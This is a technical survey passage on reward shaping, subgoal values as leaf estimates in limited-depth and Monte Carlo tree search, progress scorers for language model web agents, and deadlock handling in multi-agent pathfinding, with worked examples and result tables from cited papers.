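In a simple example, a writer drafts a report and a reviewer accepts the draft or sends it back. The potential is 0 without a draft and 10 with one, and γ is 0.9. If each turn's shaping reward goes only to the agent that acted, the writer earns 9 for every draft and the reviewer loses 10 for every draft it returns. The writer can then gain reward by repeatedly submitting bad drafts, and the reviewer can avoid the loss by accepting them. If both agents receive both rewards, the discounted rewards for a draft and its rejection add up to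 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 for each agent.

Sharing the rewards removes these incentives but gives the agents less information about whose turn helped. Chen and colleagues' message-replacement method provides that information without subgoals. However, it needs several extra continuations for every message it tests, while a subgoal checker needs only the original run. If the team never succeeds, every continuation ends with a reward of 0, so only the subgoals can distinguish a useful message from a useless one.

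## How subgoal values steer a search of limited depth

Subgoal values can also guide agents that don't learn. A planner that compares sequences of H steps misses any reward that comes later. A potential can stand in for that reward. It can also change what the planner does, even though it leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

### A potential works as a leaf value

Suppose the planner adds the shaping reward γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to every step of its look-ahead. The potentials in the middle cancel, as they do over a whole episode. If G is the discounted task reward within the H steps, a sequence scores

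G + γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀)

Every sequence starts in the current state, so the last term lowers all the scores by the same amount. The planner would therefore rank the sequences identically if it dropped the shaping reward and used Φ as its leaf value, making each score G + γᴴΦ(s_H).

In the parts task, let the potentials again be 0, 10 and 15 in states 0, 1 and 2, and 0 after delivery. A one-step search from state 1 that uses Φ as the leaf value scores mounting the part at 13.5, waiting at 9 and taking the part back at 0. Each score is 10 higher than the shaping reward for the same step.

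Over a whole episode, the potential of the last state is zero, so it doesn't affect the total reward. If a search stops in the middle of the task, the potential of the state where it stops does affect the total, and can guide the planner or mislead it.

### How far the robots must look ahead

The table shows the best score that a search from state 0 finds for each first action.

| Steps ahead | Place, no leaf value | Wait, no leaf value | Place, with potentials | Wait, with potentials |
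|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 12.15 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 16.2 | 0 | 16.2 | 10.9 |

Without leaf values, the robots must search three steps ahead, as far as the delivery, to have a reason to place the part. With the potentials, one step is enough. In the later states, the robots also choose mounting (13.5 against 9 for waiting) and delivering (20 against 13.5) with one-step searches, so they complete the task.

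Now suppose the supplier can hand the part directly to the assembler, which makes the delivery worth 18. Suppose also that the program detects completed subgoals through a sensor in the counter. A part that never touches the counter doesn't trigger the sensor, so the program gives the state after a handover a potential of 0.

| First action | True value | Score, one step ahead | Score, two steps ahead |
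|---|---|---|---|
| Place the part on the counter | 16.2 | 9 | 12.15 |
| Hand it over directly | 18 | 0 | 18 |

A one-step search takes the slower route, while a two-step search reaches the delivery and finds the handover, which is optimal with or without shaping. A learner could discover this with enough practice, because its estimates come to include the later steps that cancel the early gain, but the one-step planner chooses a route before its search reaches those steps.

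A short search can even prevent the robots from finishing. If the mounted part has a potential of 25, delivering it scores 20. Waiting throughout scores 0.9 × 25 = 22.5 in a one-step search and 0.81 × 25 = 20.25 in a two-step search. With either search, the robots wait, return to the same state and wait again, so they never deliver the part. In a three-step search, waiting throughout scores only 18.2, so the robots deliver. The shaping formula is correct here, including the discount factor, so the failure is caused by combining a high potential with a short search.

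Accurate leaf values reduce the risk of choosing a worse action. If every leaf value is within ε of the true value V\*, an exhaustive search of depth H scores each action within γᴴε of its true value. It can then prefer a worse action only if the two actions' true values differ by at most 2γᴴε. This bound is often very loose. In the sensor example, the largest error is 20 and the two routes differ by 1.8, so the bound guarantees the better route only at a depth of 30 steps or more, although two are enough.

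### Monte Carlo tree search

An exhaustive search soon becomes too expensive, because the number of joint sequences grows exponentially with their length. Monte Carlo tree search samples sequences instead and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. It repeats four steps, which *Planning Task Shielding* (2026) describes as follows:

1. **Selection:** starting from the current state, the search follows actions already in its tree until it reaches a leaf.
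2. **Expansion:** it tries a new action there and adds the resulting state to the tree.
3. **Simulation:** it estimates the value of the new state, typically by playing on with a simple policy.
4. **Backpropagation:** it uses the result to update the averages of all the actions that led there.

For selection, a popular rule called UCT chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + C √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

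Q is the average return so far, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the action in that state. The constant C is typically √2 when returns lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a search has visited state 0 of the parts task 20 times, trying placing 16 times and waiting 4 times. After dividing the returns by 20, the average is 0.6 for placing and 0.4 for waiting. Placing scores 0.6 + 0.61 = 1.21 and waiting scores 0.4 + 1.22 = 1.62, so the search tries waiting next, despite its lower average.

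Subgoal values most often enter the search at the simulation step. As *GLIDE* (2026) notes, language model planners sometimes replace the simulation, which takes a lot of computation, with a learned value function or a heuristic. The original parts task doesn't need this because random simulations already rank the states correctly. If the robots choose uniformly at random among the available steps, they earn an average of 9.8 from state 0, 12 from state 1 and 18.2 from state 2. In a long task, nearly every random simulation ends without a reward, so a leaf value based on subgoals may be the only thing that distinguishes the states.

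If the simulations run to the end of the episode, adding potential-based shaping to their rewards does not change how the search ranks actions. The final potential is zero, so all the returns from a given state shift by the same amount. The designer could still use the potential to choose better actions during the simulations, or add it to an action's selection score until the action has enough visits for a reliable average.

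If the simulations stop early, the potential of the last state, s_H, affects the averages computed during backpropagation. For a state s at depth d, shaping adds γᴴ⁻ᵈΦ(s_H) − Φ(s) to the return from that point. The second term is the same for all actions available in s, so UCT makes the same selections as it would with Φ as a leaf value.

*Decentralized Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Hierarchical Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) adds such shaping to a search for several cars. Each car's potential rises as it approaches its desired speed and lane. Some actions in this search, such as changing lanes, last several time steps. For an action of τ steps, the shaping reward is γ^τ Φ(last state) − Φ(first state), which equals the discounted sum of the shaping rewards for the individual steps. In the parts task, "place and mount" earns 0.81 × 15 = 12.15 as one action and 9 + 0.9 ×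 3.5 = 12.15 as two separate steps.

### Where unrestricted rewards do better

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, proved that potentials and leaf values are equivalent, then asked whether other forms of reward could help a planner more. In their approach, the designer measures success by the task reward but gives the planner a different reward, looking for the one that leads this particular planner to collect the most task reward.

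Their equivalence proof uses the same cancellation as above. They note that a constant difference in returns doesn't guarantee identical behaviour in every approximate planner, but it does in the ones they tested. They also prove that some rewards can express preferences that no potential can. For example, placing the part and taking it back leads from state 0 to state 0 in two steps, and so does waiting twice. Neither earns any task reward, so every potential gives them the same score. For the same reason, potentials can't reward loops. An event bonus for placing the part would give the two sequences different scores.

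This extra freedom doesn't help a planner that examines every sequence and computes exact averages over chance events. Its only error comes from stopping early, and using V\* as the leaf value already corrects that. Planners that do less computation also make errors higher up in the tree, and Sorg and colleagues studied two such planners.

Sparse Sampling draws only a few possible next states for each action, so its estimates are noisy, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. If two actions are both worth 10 and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12, the higher estimate is 11 on average. These errors accumulate as the search gets deeper.

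UCT's early simulations also include many bad actions, which lower the averages of good routes. Suppose a maze has a short corridor worth 0.8 and a detour worth 0.5. If six of the first ten simulations in the corridor fall into a pit and return only 0.2, the corridor's average is 0.44, and the detour looks better. An event bonus of 0.1 for entering the corridor would raise that average to 0.54 and correct the order. A potential on the corridor's first square would not help, because the search subtracts it as soon as the simulation moves on.

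Sorg and colleagues tested this in the Marble Maze, a 5-by-5 grid with eight pits and with the start and goal in opposite corners. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and returned the agent to the start, while falling into a pit returned it without a reward. Each trial used a new random, solvable maze. The agents learned how the maze worked by counting what followed each action, while a gradient method adjusted their rewards to increase the task reward. The unrestricted reward had one number for each combination of state, action and next state, while the potential had one for each state.

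In the test of Sparse Sampling, moves failed 20% of the time and the planner drew two next states per action. Over 100 trials, the planner earned more task reward with the unrestricted rewards than with leaf values at every search depth from 1 to 4. Even with V\* as the leaf value, a one-step search worked better than a three-step search. Once the leaf values are accurate, searching deeper adds more sampling error than it removes.

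In their UCT experiments, Sorg and colleagues made all moves reliable, which removed the sampling error but left the effect of bad early simulations. Each search used 100 simulations. With unrestricted rewards, the agents came close to the best possible performance at every depth from 1 to 15. Learned leaf values worked better at depth 5 than at depth 15. At depth 5 they also beat V\*, because learning could partly compensate for the planner's mistakes.

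The mazes were tiny, and a table with an entry for every transition isn't feasible in a large task. The tuned rewards also fit the errors of one planner at one depth. Unlike a potential, they don't guarantee that a more thorough planner using them would still choose well.

### Planning with incomplete information

An agent that can't see the whole state can plan with a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, Eck, Soh and colleagues (2013) extended potentials to beliefs. They state that the shaping reward, γΦ(next belief) − Φ(belief), leaves the optimal policy unchanged, as with ordinary states.

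The choice of potential determines whether a short search favors gathering information. Suppose the assembler can't see the counter but believes there is a 60% chance that a part is there. The designer could average the potentials of the possible states, which gives 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the assembler looks at the counter, its potential becomes 10 with a 60% chance and 0 otherwise, which is still 6 on average. Looking therefore earns 0.9 × 6 − 6 = −0.6, the same as waiting. The designer could instead use 10 times the probability of the more likely state. Looking then raises the potential from 6 to 10 whatever the assembler sees, and earns 0.9 × 10 − 6 = 3.

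Eck and colleagues tested three potentials in RockSample, where a robot checks rocks of unknown quality before deciding which to sample. Sampling a good rock gives a reward of 10, sampling a bad one gives −10, and leaving the grid gives 10. With a short search and no shaping, the robot usually took the certain reward for leaving and missed the good rocks. One potential measured certainty about the rocks, another favoured being close to uncertain rocks, and the third favoured beliefs in which the robot was sure about the rocks before leaving. All three increased the task reward at the shortest search depths, and none significantly reduced it at greater depths. The third helped most by far, but it was designed specifically to stop the robot from leaving too early.

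*Information Particle Filter Tree* (Fischer and Taş, 2020) used certainty as a potential in Monte Carlo tree search. In its Light Dark task, an agent on a line earns 100 for stopping at the origin, loses 100 for stopping elsewhere, and loses 1 for each move. It can measure its position well only near a light at position 10, so it should often move away from the goal first. In Laser Tag, an agent has to find and tag a moving target. The table shows the average task reward over 1,000 runs, with at most one second of computation per step. PFT-DPW is the planner they modified, and POMCPOW is another planner for tasks with hidden states.

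| Planner | Light Dark, moves up to 10 | Continuous Light Dark, moves up to 3 | Laser Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty potential | 55.4 | 32.3 | −8.9 |
| Same, without the discount factor | 58.2 | 35.9 | −9.0 |
| PFT-DPW | 57.4 | −19.6 | −12.0 |
| POMCPOW | 58.6 | −2.9 | −9.9 |

The potential made little difference in the easy version, where one move can take the agent from the light to the goal. It helped greatly in the continuous version, which has noisier measurements and needs several moves. The gain in Laser Tag was smaller because, according to Fischer and Taş, searching for the target already provides information.

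The version without the discount factor did about as well, although the theorem doesn't cover it. The weight of the potential mattered more. In the continuous task, performance was near its best for weights between 60 and 120. Higher weights made the agent gather too much information, and lower weights brought it closer to PFT-DPW. The weight of a correct potential would make no difference to a planner that could search to the end.

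### Searching from subgoal to subgoal

Noisy values cause less trouble if a search compares states that are further apart. Neighbouring states may differ by only one step in their true distance to the goal, so a small error can reverse their ranking. *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (Zawalski, Góral and colleagues, 2024) compares ordinary searches with searches that move from subgoal to subgoal. In a subgoal search, one network proposes states several steps ahead, another finds the actions that lead there, and the value function scores only the proposed states.

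A formula gives the expected progress of a search in a simplified model. If value estimates are off by up to 20 steps in either direction, a search over single actions advances 0.025 steps per action, while a search over subgoals up to eight steps away advances 0.175, seven times as much. With perfect values, the two perform similarly. Experiments with artificial noise on puzzles such as the Rubik's Cube showed the same pattern.

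Subgoals also helped the search avoid dead ends in Sokoban, a puzzle where a badly placed box can make the goal unreachable. Dead ends made up 22.0% of the states in Monte Carlo tree search, 13.7% in A\* and 8.9% in the best subgoal search. But the advantage disappeared on the Rubik's Cube and a sliding puzzle when the training examples all came from one source, which made the value estimates more consistent. Subgoals that were too far away failed on unfamiliar Sokoban layouts, because the network proposed states that the agent couldn't reach.

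Zawalski and colleagues counted every state that a search visited, including those between subgoals. Some earlier studies counted only the subgoals, which understated how much computation subgoal searches needed.

### Progress scores for language model agents

A language model agent can search by proposing several actions, scoring them and continuing with the best. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) identifies the evaluation function as the main difference between methods that use Monte Carlo tree search. Some methods score only the final outcome, while others score intermediate steps, much as a planner does with subgoal values.

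The simplest version looks only one action ahead. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write a checklist of subgoals for a web task and to estimate how far each action advances it. A completed item counts fully and one in progress counts half. An agent proposes five actions at each step and carries out the one with the highest score. The table gives the share of the 165 WebArena-Lite tasks that the agent solved.

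| Model that acts | No scores | Scores from GPT-4o-mini | Scores from Web-Shepherd (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.6% | 24.2% | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 26.7% | 39.4% |

Both scorers in this table used a checklist. Without one, GPT-4o-mini's scores lowered its own success rate to 15.8%. A poor scorer can be worse than none, especially for an agent that often chooses well by itself. Web-Shepherd also made a mistake typical of short searches. For example, it gave a low score to scrolling down when this would have revealed the necessary information one step later. Sometimes the checklist was wrong and included a filter that the website didn't have.

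A wider search needs a better scorer, because it has more opportunities to find an action that the scorer overrates. In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer to predict both the chance of eventual success and how much that chance changes from one step to the next. They used it in beam search, which keeps the best few partial runs at each step and extends each in several ways. The table shows success rates on 100 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The narrowest search kept two runs and tried two extensions of each, and the widest kept eight runs and tried eight extensions of each.

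| Agent and scorer | 2 × 2 | 4 × 4 | 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, outcome only | 19.5% | 18.5% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, chance of success | 30.0% | 50.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, chance and progress | 30.5% | 51.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, outcome only | 51.0% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, chance of success | 50.5% | 59.0% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, chance and progress | 61.0% | 72.5% | 76.0% |

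With the outcome scorer, the smaller agent's success rate fell by more than half as the search widened. But progress scores didn't help everywhere. In TextCraft, a crafting game, the smaller agent reached 32.9% using the widest search with progress scores, no better than when it was trained on its own successful runs and used no search.

*Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) found a similar decline on mathematical problems. A standard tree search became less accurate beyond a moderate number of simulations, even though it explored more of the tree. The paper's alternative method, which chooses branches differently, made use of the extra simulations.

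### What the search costs

Searching takes many more model calls than acting directly, so a fair test gives both methods the same budget. According to Kim and colleagues, a tree search using only GPT-4o would cost about $14,000 on the 812 WebArena tasks, or $17 per task. They estimated that Web-Shepherd's scores cost about a hundredth as much as GPT-4o's.

*Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng et al., 2026) does this for questions that require several Wikipedia searches. A language model estimates how much each step has added to what the agent knows. If a step adds nothing, the agent tries a different direction, and if the total is high enough, it answers. The probability of continuing from a state is proportional to its value raised to the power 1/r, where r is the share of the budget that remains. A state worth 0.8 is therefore twice as likely to be chosen as one worth 0.4 when the full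 budget remains, and 16 times as likely when a quarter remains.

The comparison method used its budget for separate attempts and took the most common answer. With ten searches per question, Li and colleagues measured GPT-OSS-20B's share of exactly correct answers, averaged over four question sets.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Separate attempts | 26.8% |
| Tree with random choices | 21.5% |
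| Tree with progress scores | 30.9% |
| Tree with progress scores and the budget rule | 38.8% |

The tree alone made results worse because it spread the budget over too many directions. With only five searches, the full method got 33.8% right, slightly more than separate attempts got with twenty (33.4%). Li and colleagues also proved that their method will very probably produce an answer if the budget is large enough. The proof assumes that some path always makes measurable progress, and it doesn't show that the answer will be correct.

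The method adds up the estimated progress of each step, so a state's value can depend on how the agent got there. If the scorer gave a little credit to each of several redundant searches, the total could be high. A potential would give two routes to the same state the same value.

*Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search* (2026) explains why standard Monte Carlo tree search also wastes small budgets. After only a few visits, the exploration bonus in the selection rule outweighs the differences in score. The proposed method spreads close scores further apart and creates new branches only where the score justifies using more of the budget. The method's average relative gain was 5.5%.

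On a live website, the agent may also have to carry out an action to see where it leads, and then find its way back. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each part of such a search contributed on 155 tasks with GPT-4o.

| Version | Tasks solved | Actions generated per task |
|---|---|---|
| One proposed action per step, with invalid ones removed | 53.5% | 8.7 |
| Several different proposals per step | 54.8% | 25.3 |
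| With basic tree search | 51.6% | 24.8 |
| Full system | 60.0% | 31.3 |

Basic tree search solved five fewer tasks than choosing among several proposals without tree search. The full system solved ten more tasks than the version with one proposal per step, but it generated 3.6 times as many actions. Most of the full system's improvement over basic tree search came from a rule that chooses actions by safety as well as score and postpones those that might be irreversible.

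Some actions, such as submitting a form, change the website permanently and can make earlier pages in the tree unreachable. After such an action, WebOperator discards the old tree and starts a new one from the current page. It uses simple rules to flag risky actions in advance and checks the network traffic afterwards. Only about 37% of the flagged actions changed anything permanently, so the rules often made the agent postpone harmless actions.

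## Searching for joint plans when subgoals conflict

A multi-agent search usually adds up the agents' progress towards their subgoals and uses the sum to ignore most joint actions. But an agent that moves towards its own subgoal can block another, and sometimes an agent has to move away from its subgoal so that the team can finish. A search guided by subgoal values may then discard a step that the joint plan requires.

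### Two robots in a corridor

Suppose a corridor has five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5, and cell 3 has a side bay with room for one robot. Robot A stands in cell 3 and must reach cell 5. Robot B stands in cell 4 and must reach cell 1. At each time step, a robot can wait or move to a neighbouring cell. The robots can't share a cell or swap places, but one may enter a cell as the other leaves it.

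A is two moves from its goal and would be three moves away in the bay, so if it judges moves by its own distance to the goal, it prefers waiting to entering the bay. Looking further ahead doesn't help as long as A treats B as a fixed obstacle, because cell 4 then stays blocked. B can't move forward either, since A is in cell 3, so both robots wait forever.

A joint search that adds up the two distances finds a way past:

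| Time step | A's cell | B's cell | A's distance | B's distance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | bay | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robots have nine legal joint actions at the start. Five raise the sum, so a search that tries the lowest sums first can set those aside. The other four leave it at 5: both robots wait, A enters the bay as B moves to cell 3, A backs into cell 2 as B moves to cell 3, or B backs into cell 5 as A moves to cell 4. The search has to look two steps ahead to choose between these four, because only then does entering the bay lead to a sum of 3, while the other three lead to 5 at best.

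Without the rule that lets a robot enter a cell as the other leaves it, B has to wait until A is in the bay, and the sum goes 5, 6, 5, 4. The search must then look three steps ahead before the pass looks better than waiting.

### Independent, serialisable and conflicting subgoals

*Divide and Conquer in Multi-agent Planning* (Ephrati and Rosenschein, 1994) uses two definitions from Richard Korf. Subgoals are independent if the plans that achieve them do not interact. They are serialisable if the agents can achieve them in some order without undoing any they have already achieved. Here, subgoals conflict if a step towards one blocks or undoes a step towards another.

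If A and B were in separate corridors, their subgoals would be independent. In the shared corridor the subgoals conflict, but they are still serialisable, because B can reach cell 1 first and A can then reach cell 5 without disturbing B. A has to move away from its goal on the way, but serialisability requires only that achieved subgoals stay achieved. A sum of distances also counts partial progress, so it can penalise a step that every solution needs.

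The order of the subgoals can matter too. If A's goal were cell 3, where it already stands, B couldn't get past A without undoing A's subgoal. The robots would have to achieve B's subgoal before A's.

### A joint search guided by separate plans

Ephrati and Rosenschein start with how much search it takes to plan for all agents at once. If one action can lead to an average of b new states and the best plan has d steps, a single planner has to examine on the order of bᵈ states. If any of n agents could carry out each action, this grows to (nb)ᵈ.

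Suppose the goal splits into n independent or serialisable subgoals, each with smaller values bᵢ ≈ b/n and dᵢ ≈ d/n. Planning for one subgoal then means searching on the order of (nbᵢ)^(dᵢ) states. If each agent considers only its own actions, this falls to bᵢ^(dᵢ), and the agents can all plan at the same time. With three agents, b = 6 and d = 9, the central planner has to search 18⁹, or about 198 billion, states. A planner for one subgoal has to search 6³ = 216, or 2³ = 8 if it considers only one agent's actions.

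If the subgoals interact, the agents still have to merge their plans. Ephrati and Rosenschein do this with A\*, which always extends the partial plan with the lowest value of

f = g + h

where g is the cost so far and h estimates the remaining cost. Each agent reports how much of its own sub-plan remains, and h is the sum of these reports. At every step, the agents announce which facts from their sub-plans the team could make true next, using at most one action per agent. They then bid for the necessary actions, and the cheapest bidder gets the job. An agent that planned for a subgoal may therefore leave the work to another.

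Each report is exact for an agent acting alone, so the sum is exact if the subgoals are independent. Interference makes the sum too low. In the corridor, if every step counts as 1 for each robot that hasn't yet arrived, the reports add up to 2 + 3 = 5, but the true total is 7 because A needs two extra steps. A\* still finds an optimal plan when h is too low, although it may examine more states.

When the agents' plans overlap, the sum of their cost estimates is too high. In an example with three agents building an arch from four blocks, the initial estimates are 7, 2 and 14, a total of 23, but the finished plan costs 19. Two agents had each planned to move the same block out of the way. The third agent, which planned the top of the arch, ends up doing no physical work. When the heuristic h is too high, the first complete plan may not be the cheapest, so the agents have to decide how much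 longer to search.

Including the merging, the cost is on the order of

(largest bᵢ to the power dᵢ) + b × n × q × d

where q measures how much the sub-plans overlap. In the numerical example this is 8 + 162q, so almost all the work is in the merging, but it's still tiny compared with 198 billion. The bound assumes that each agent knows in advance how deep to search for enough alternative sub-plans. Ephrati and Rosenschein call this assumption unrealistic, and note that agents must search deeper when their sub-plans interact more.

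They also let the agents start acting before the plan is complete. The result can then differ from the best plan by at most the largest net effect of interference and overlap. With a shorter look-ahead, the method becomes more like hill climbing, which always takes the step that looks best immediately. In the corridor, hill climbing would have to choose arbitrarily among four joint actions that each have a sum of 5.

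### Solving one agent's problem at a time

The planner ADP, described in *Multiagent Classical Planning* (Crosby, 2014), avoids searching over joint actions. It first identifies the agents from an ordinary description of the task by looking for groups of variables that only one agent's actions can change, such as a vehicle's position. Crosby found this structure in 15 of 36 types of competition problem.

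ADP then generates subgoals for coordination. Each agent works out which facts it could make true by itself if no action ever made a fact false. The agents pool these facts and repeat the process from the combined set. In the competition problems, all the goals became reachable after at most three rounds. ADP traces each goal back to the first-round facts it depends on and makes those facts subgoals. It selects the agent with the most subgoals and searches that agent's problem alone. When the agent finishes or reaches a dead end, ADP generates new subgoals.

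In the corridor, "cell 3 is free" would become a subgoal for A, because B needs that cell. A can achieve this by entering the bay or by backing into cell 2, where it still blocks B. In a similar case that Crosby describes, one robot moves off a square that another needs but stops in the only approach to it. ADP generates the next subgoal, rejects returning to the earlier position because it has already searched that state, and moves the robot into a side cell.

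Crosby compared ADP with FF, which uses similar estimates without dividing the problem between agents, and with LAMA, which uses landmarks. Each planner had five minutes per problem. The table shows the total search time in seconds for the problems that all three solved.

| Type of problem | ADP | FF | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rovers | 1.25 | 30 | 169 |
| Logistics | 20.4 | 388 | 191 |
| Airport | 0.89 | 148 | 68 |
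| Depot | 155 | 285 | 171 |
| Woodworking | 80.8 | 67.9 | 241 |
| Storage | 15.1 | 1.52 | 4.22 |

In the rover problems, at least one rover can always achieve each goal by itself, so the agents hardly need to coordinate. The logistics problems require coordination because vehicles have to pass packages to each other, but ADP was still much faster. It gained little in the depot problems, where over 90% of the actions affect variables that the agents share. In the storage problems, it was ten times slower than FF, and its plans cost almost three times as much.

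In the airport problems, planes can block each other on the ground, and ADP may move one plane towards its subgoals in a way that makes another plane's goal unreachable. It detects this only when it next generates subgoals, and then it has to search back through all the states in between. ADP failed on three airport problems that at least one of the other planners solved, though it was the only one to solve 13 others. Crosby tried checking for blocked agents during each agent's search, but in most problems the checks took more time than they saved.

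### Rewarding cells on each agent's shortest path

In multi-agent pathfinding, every agent has its own destination on a shared map. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Pitanov et al., 2023) gives an agent a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and 0.1 for reaching a subgoal two steps ahead on its shortest path. The program computes this path as if the other agents weren't there, and sets a new subgoal whenever the agent reaches the old one or strays from it. The team's reward is the average of all the agents' rewards.

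Averaging lets the search find moves like A's step into the bay. B's first subgoal is cell 2, which it can reach in two steps if A gets out of the way. Reaching it earns the team 0.1 / 2 = 0.05, although A has made no progress of its own.

The planner also gives each agent's choice a separate node in the tree, with one branch for each of the agent's five actions, instead of using one branch for each joint action. The simulated agents move only after the last one has chosen. With 16 agents, there are still 5¹⁶, or about 153 billion, joint actions, but the search can concentrate on promising choices without listing every joint action.

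Pitanov and colleagues tested this on 100 maps they selected because the agents' shortest paths crossed unusually often. Many maps had a single central passage. The table shows how often all agents reached their destinations within 64 steps.

| Planner | 4 agents | 8 agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of joint actions, no subgoals | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent per node, no subgoals | 0% | 0% | 0% |
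| One agent per node, with subgoals | 100% | 93% | 21% |
| Separate A\* search for each agent | 75% | 39% | 0% |

Without the subgoals, the new tree shape did not help whole teams finish. With 16 agents and subgoals, 90% of agents arrived, but the whole team arrived in only 21% of the tests. The subgoals evidently helped individual agents much more reliably than they resolved the last conflicts. Choosing one joint action for 16 agents took 4.2 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds for the separate searches. The separate searches are a weak baseline because each agent treats the others as fixed obstacles and moves at random if it gets stuck.

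Four of the same researchers later built a planner in which each agent searches for itself, described in *Decentralized Monte Carlo Tree Search for Partially Observable Multi-agent Pathfinding* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2023). The planner rewards an agent only when it gets closer to its destination than ever before. The agent can't collect the reward again by moving back and forth, and it loses only time by stepping aside. In the corridor, A would earn nothing for entering the bay and returning to cell 3, and would earn its first reward in cell 4.

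Each agent in this planner sees an 11-by-11 area and maximises the total reward of the agents in view. It considers every action for itself and the two nearest agents, and only the most likely action for the rest. A small neural network predicts those actions and estimates the value of new states. Each agent receives a new destination when it reaches its current one, so Skrynnik and colleagues measured arrivals per time step. Their planner averaged 15.6% more arrivals than SCRIMP, an earlier learning method, on random maps, 46.2% more in mazes and 15.8% more in a warehouse.

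In the warehouse, the network achieved about half as many arrivals without the search. In another version, each agent searched over only its own actions and assumed the others would make their likeliest moves. This version fell further behind the full method as the warehouse filled up. Even with the full method, agents on some maps got stuck trying to get through a narrow passage from opposite ends.

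### Detecting and breaking deadlocks

Faster planners also rely on each agent's distance to its destination, and need a way to recover when this fails. *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Jain, Okumura and colleagues, 2025) builds on PIBT, a method in which each agent ranks its possible moves by distance and a higher-priority agent can push others out of its way. PIBT alone often ends in a deadlock, where no agent moves, or a livelock, where agents keep moving without making progress.

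This can happen in the corridor. If B has priority, it pushes A out of cell 3. The bay and cell 2 are both three moves from A's goal, so they rank equally. If A picks cell 2, B pushes it on into cell 1, which is B's destination, and the two get stuck.

A search called LaCAM corrects such mistakes. It uses PIBT to propose the next positions for all agents, and if these don't lead to a solution, it gradually adds constraints that force some agents to move elsewhere. It eventually finds a solution if one exists. In their planner, LaGAT, Jain and colleagues replaced the distance ranking with one from a neural network trained on solutions found by lacam3, a leading version of LaCAM. If an agent returns to the same cell with the same neighbours within a few steps, before reaching its destination, LaGAT goes back to the earlier state and uses the distance ranking for that agent.

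On small, crowded maps, LaGAT found shorter routes than lacam3, both in its first solution and after 30 seconds of improvement. Removing the deadlock detection made the solutions worse. On large, open maps, lacam3 found better first solutions, and the two were about equal after 30 seconds. LaGAT also needs several hours of extra training for each new map.

Other recent methods make one agent yield, as A does in the corridor. In *Towards Information-Optimized Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025), one agent detours to a nearby parking cell and waits there while the others pass. The program checks the new plan for collisions before accepting it. This repair changes only one agent's route and looks for parking cells only nearby, so it fails on some conflicts, such as when two agents need to swap places in the middle of a long corridor.

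*Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026) detects blocked corridors and can make an agent move to its lowest-ranked cell to clear the way. It also handles cases where an agent has reached its destination but blocks another agent's path. The other agent may push it along for many steps, even if it could return to its destination sooner by another route. To break this pattern, the program counts how often each agent has pushed each other agent and applies a limit. If the limit is too low, agents on crowded maps often leave good routes unnecessarily. *PC2P* (2026) instead looks for groups of agents that have stood still or wandered for a while, and uses an expert planner to free each group on a small local map.

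Physical robots face the same problem without a grid to simplify it. They often slow down and deadlock in narrow spaces because they're trying to avoid collisions. According to *FASTFUNNELS* (2026), designing a method that is fast and provably free of both collisions and deadlocks is still an open problem.

### Cars that make room for each other

A planner for one car can also include the progress of other cars in its score. *Decentralized Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Hierarchical Monte Carlo Tree Search* does this with the formula

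cooperative reward of car i = rᵢ + λ × (sum of the other cars' rewards)

The cooperation factor λ ranges from 0 for a selfish car to 1 for a fully cooperative one. Each car's reward covers safety, efficiency and comfort, and includes its shaping reward.

Robot A could use this formula in the corridor, with each robot's potential set to minus its distance from its goal. A two-step search would then favour the bay for any λ above 0, because after two steps A is as far from its goal as at the start, but B is two cells closer. A selfish robot would have to look three steps ahead, when its own distance would have fallen to 1. In both cases, A must also predict correctly that B will move through.

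During the search, the car planner learns multi-step manoeuvres such as overtaking and making room. In one simulation, three cars drove in the same lane, with the fastest at the back. The two rear cars learned different ways to overtake, and the front car made room for them.

In a second simulation, two cars had to avoid parked vehicles on both sides of a three-lane road. With more than about 100 iterations, the planner achieved a higher return than a search over single steps. A longer horizon made the single-step search worse because more of its random simulations ended in collisions, so almost every action looked bad and the car braked to a standstill. In a third test, an oncoming car ignored the planner's car at a bottleneck. The planner revised its plan at every step, going first if the other car was slow and waiting if it was fast. None of these tests compared the planner with and without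 shaping, so they show the value of multi-step manoeuvres and replanning, not the value of the shaping potential.

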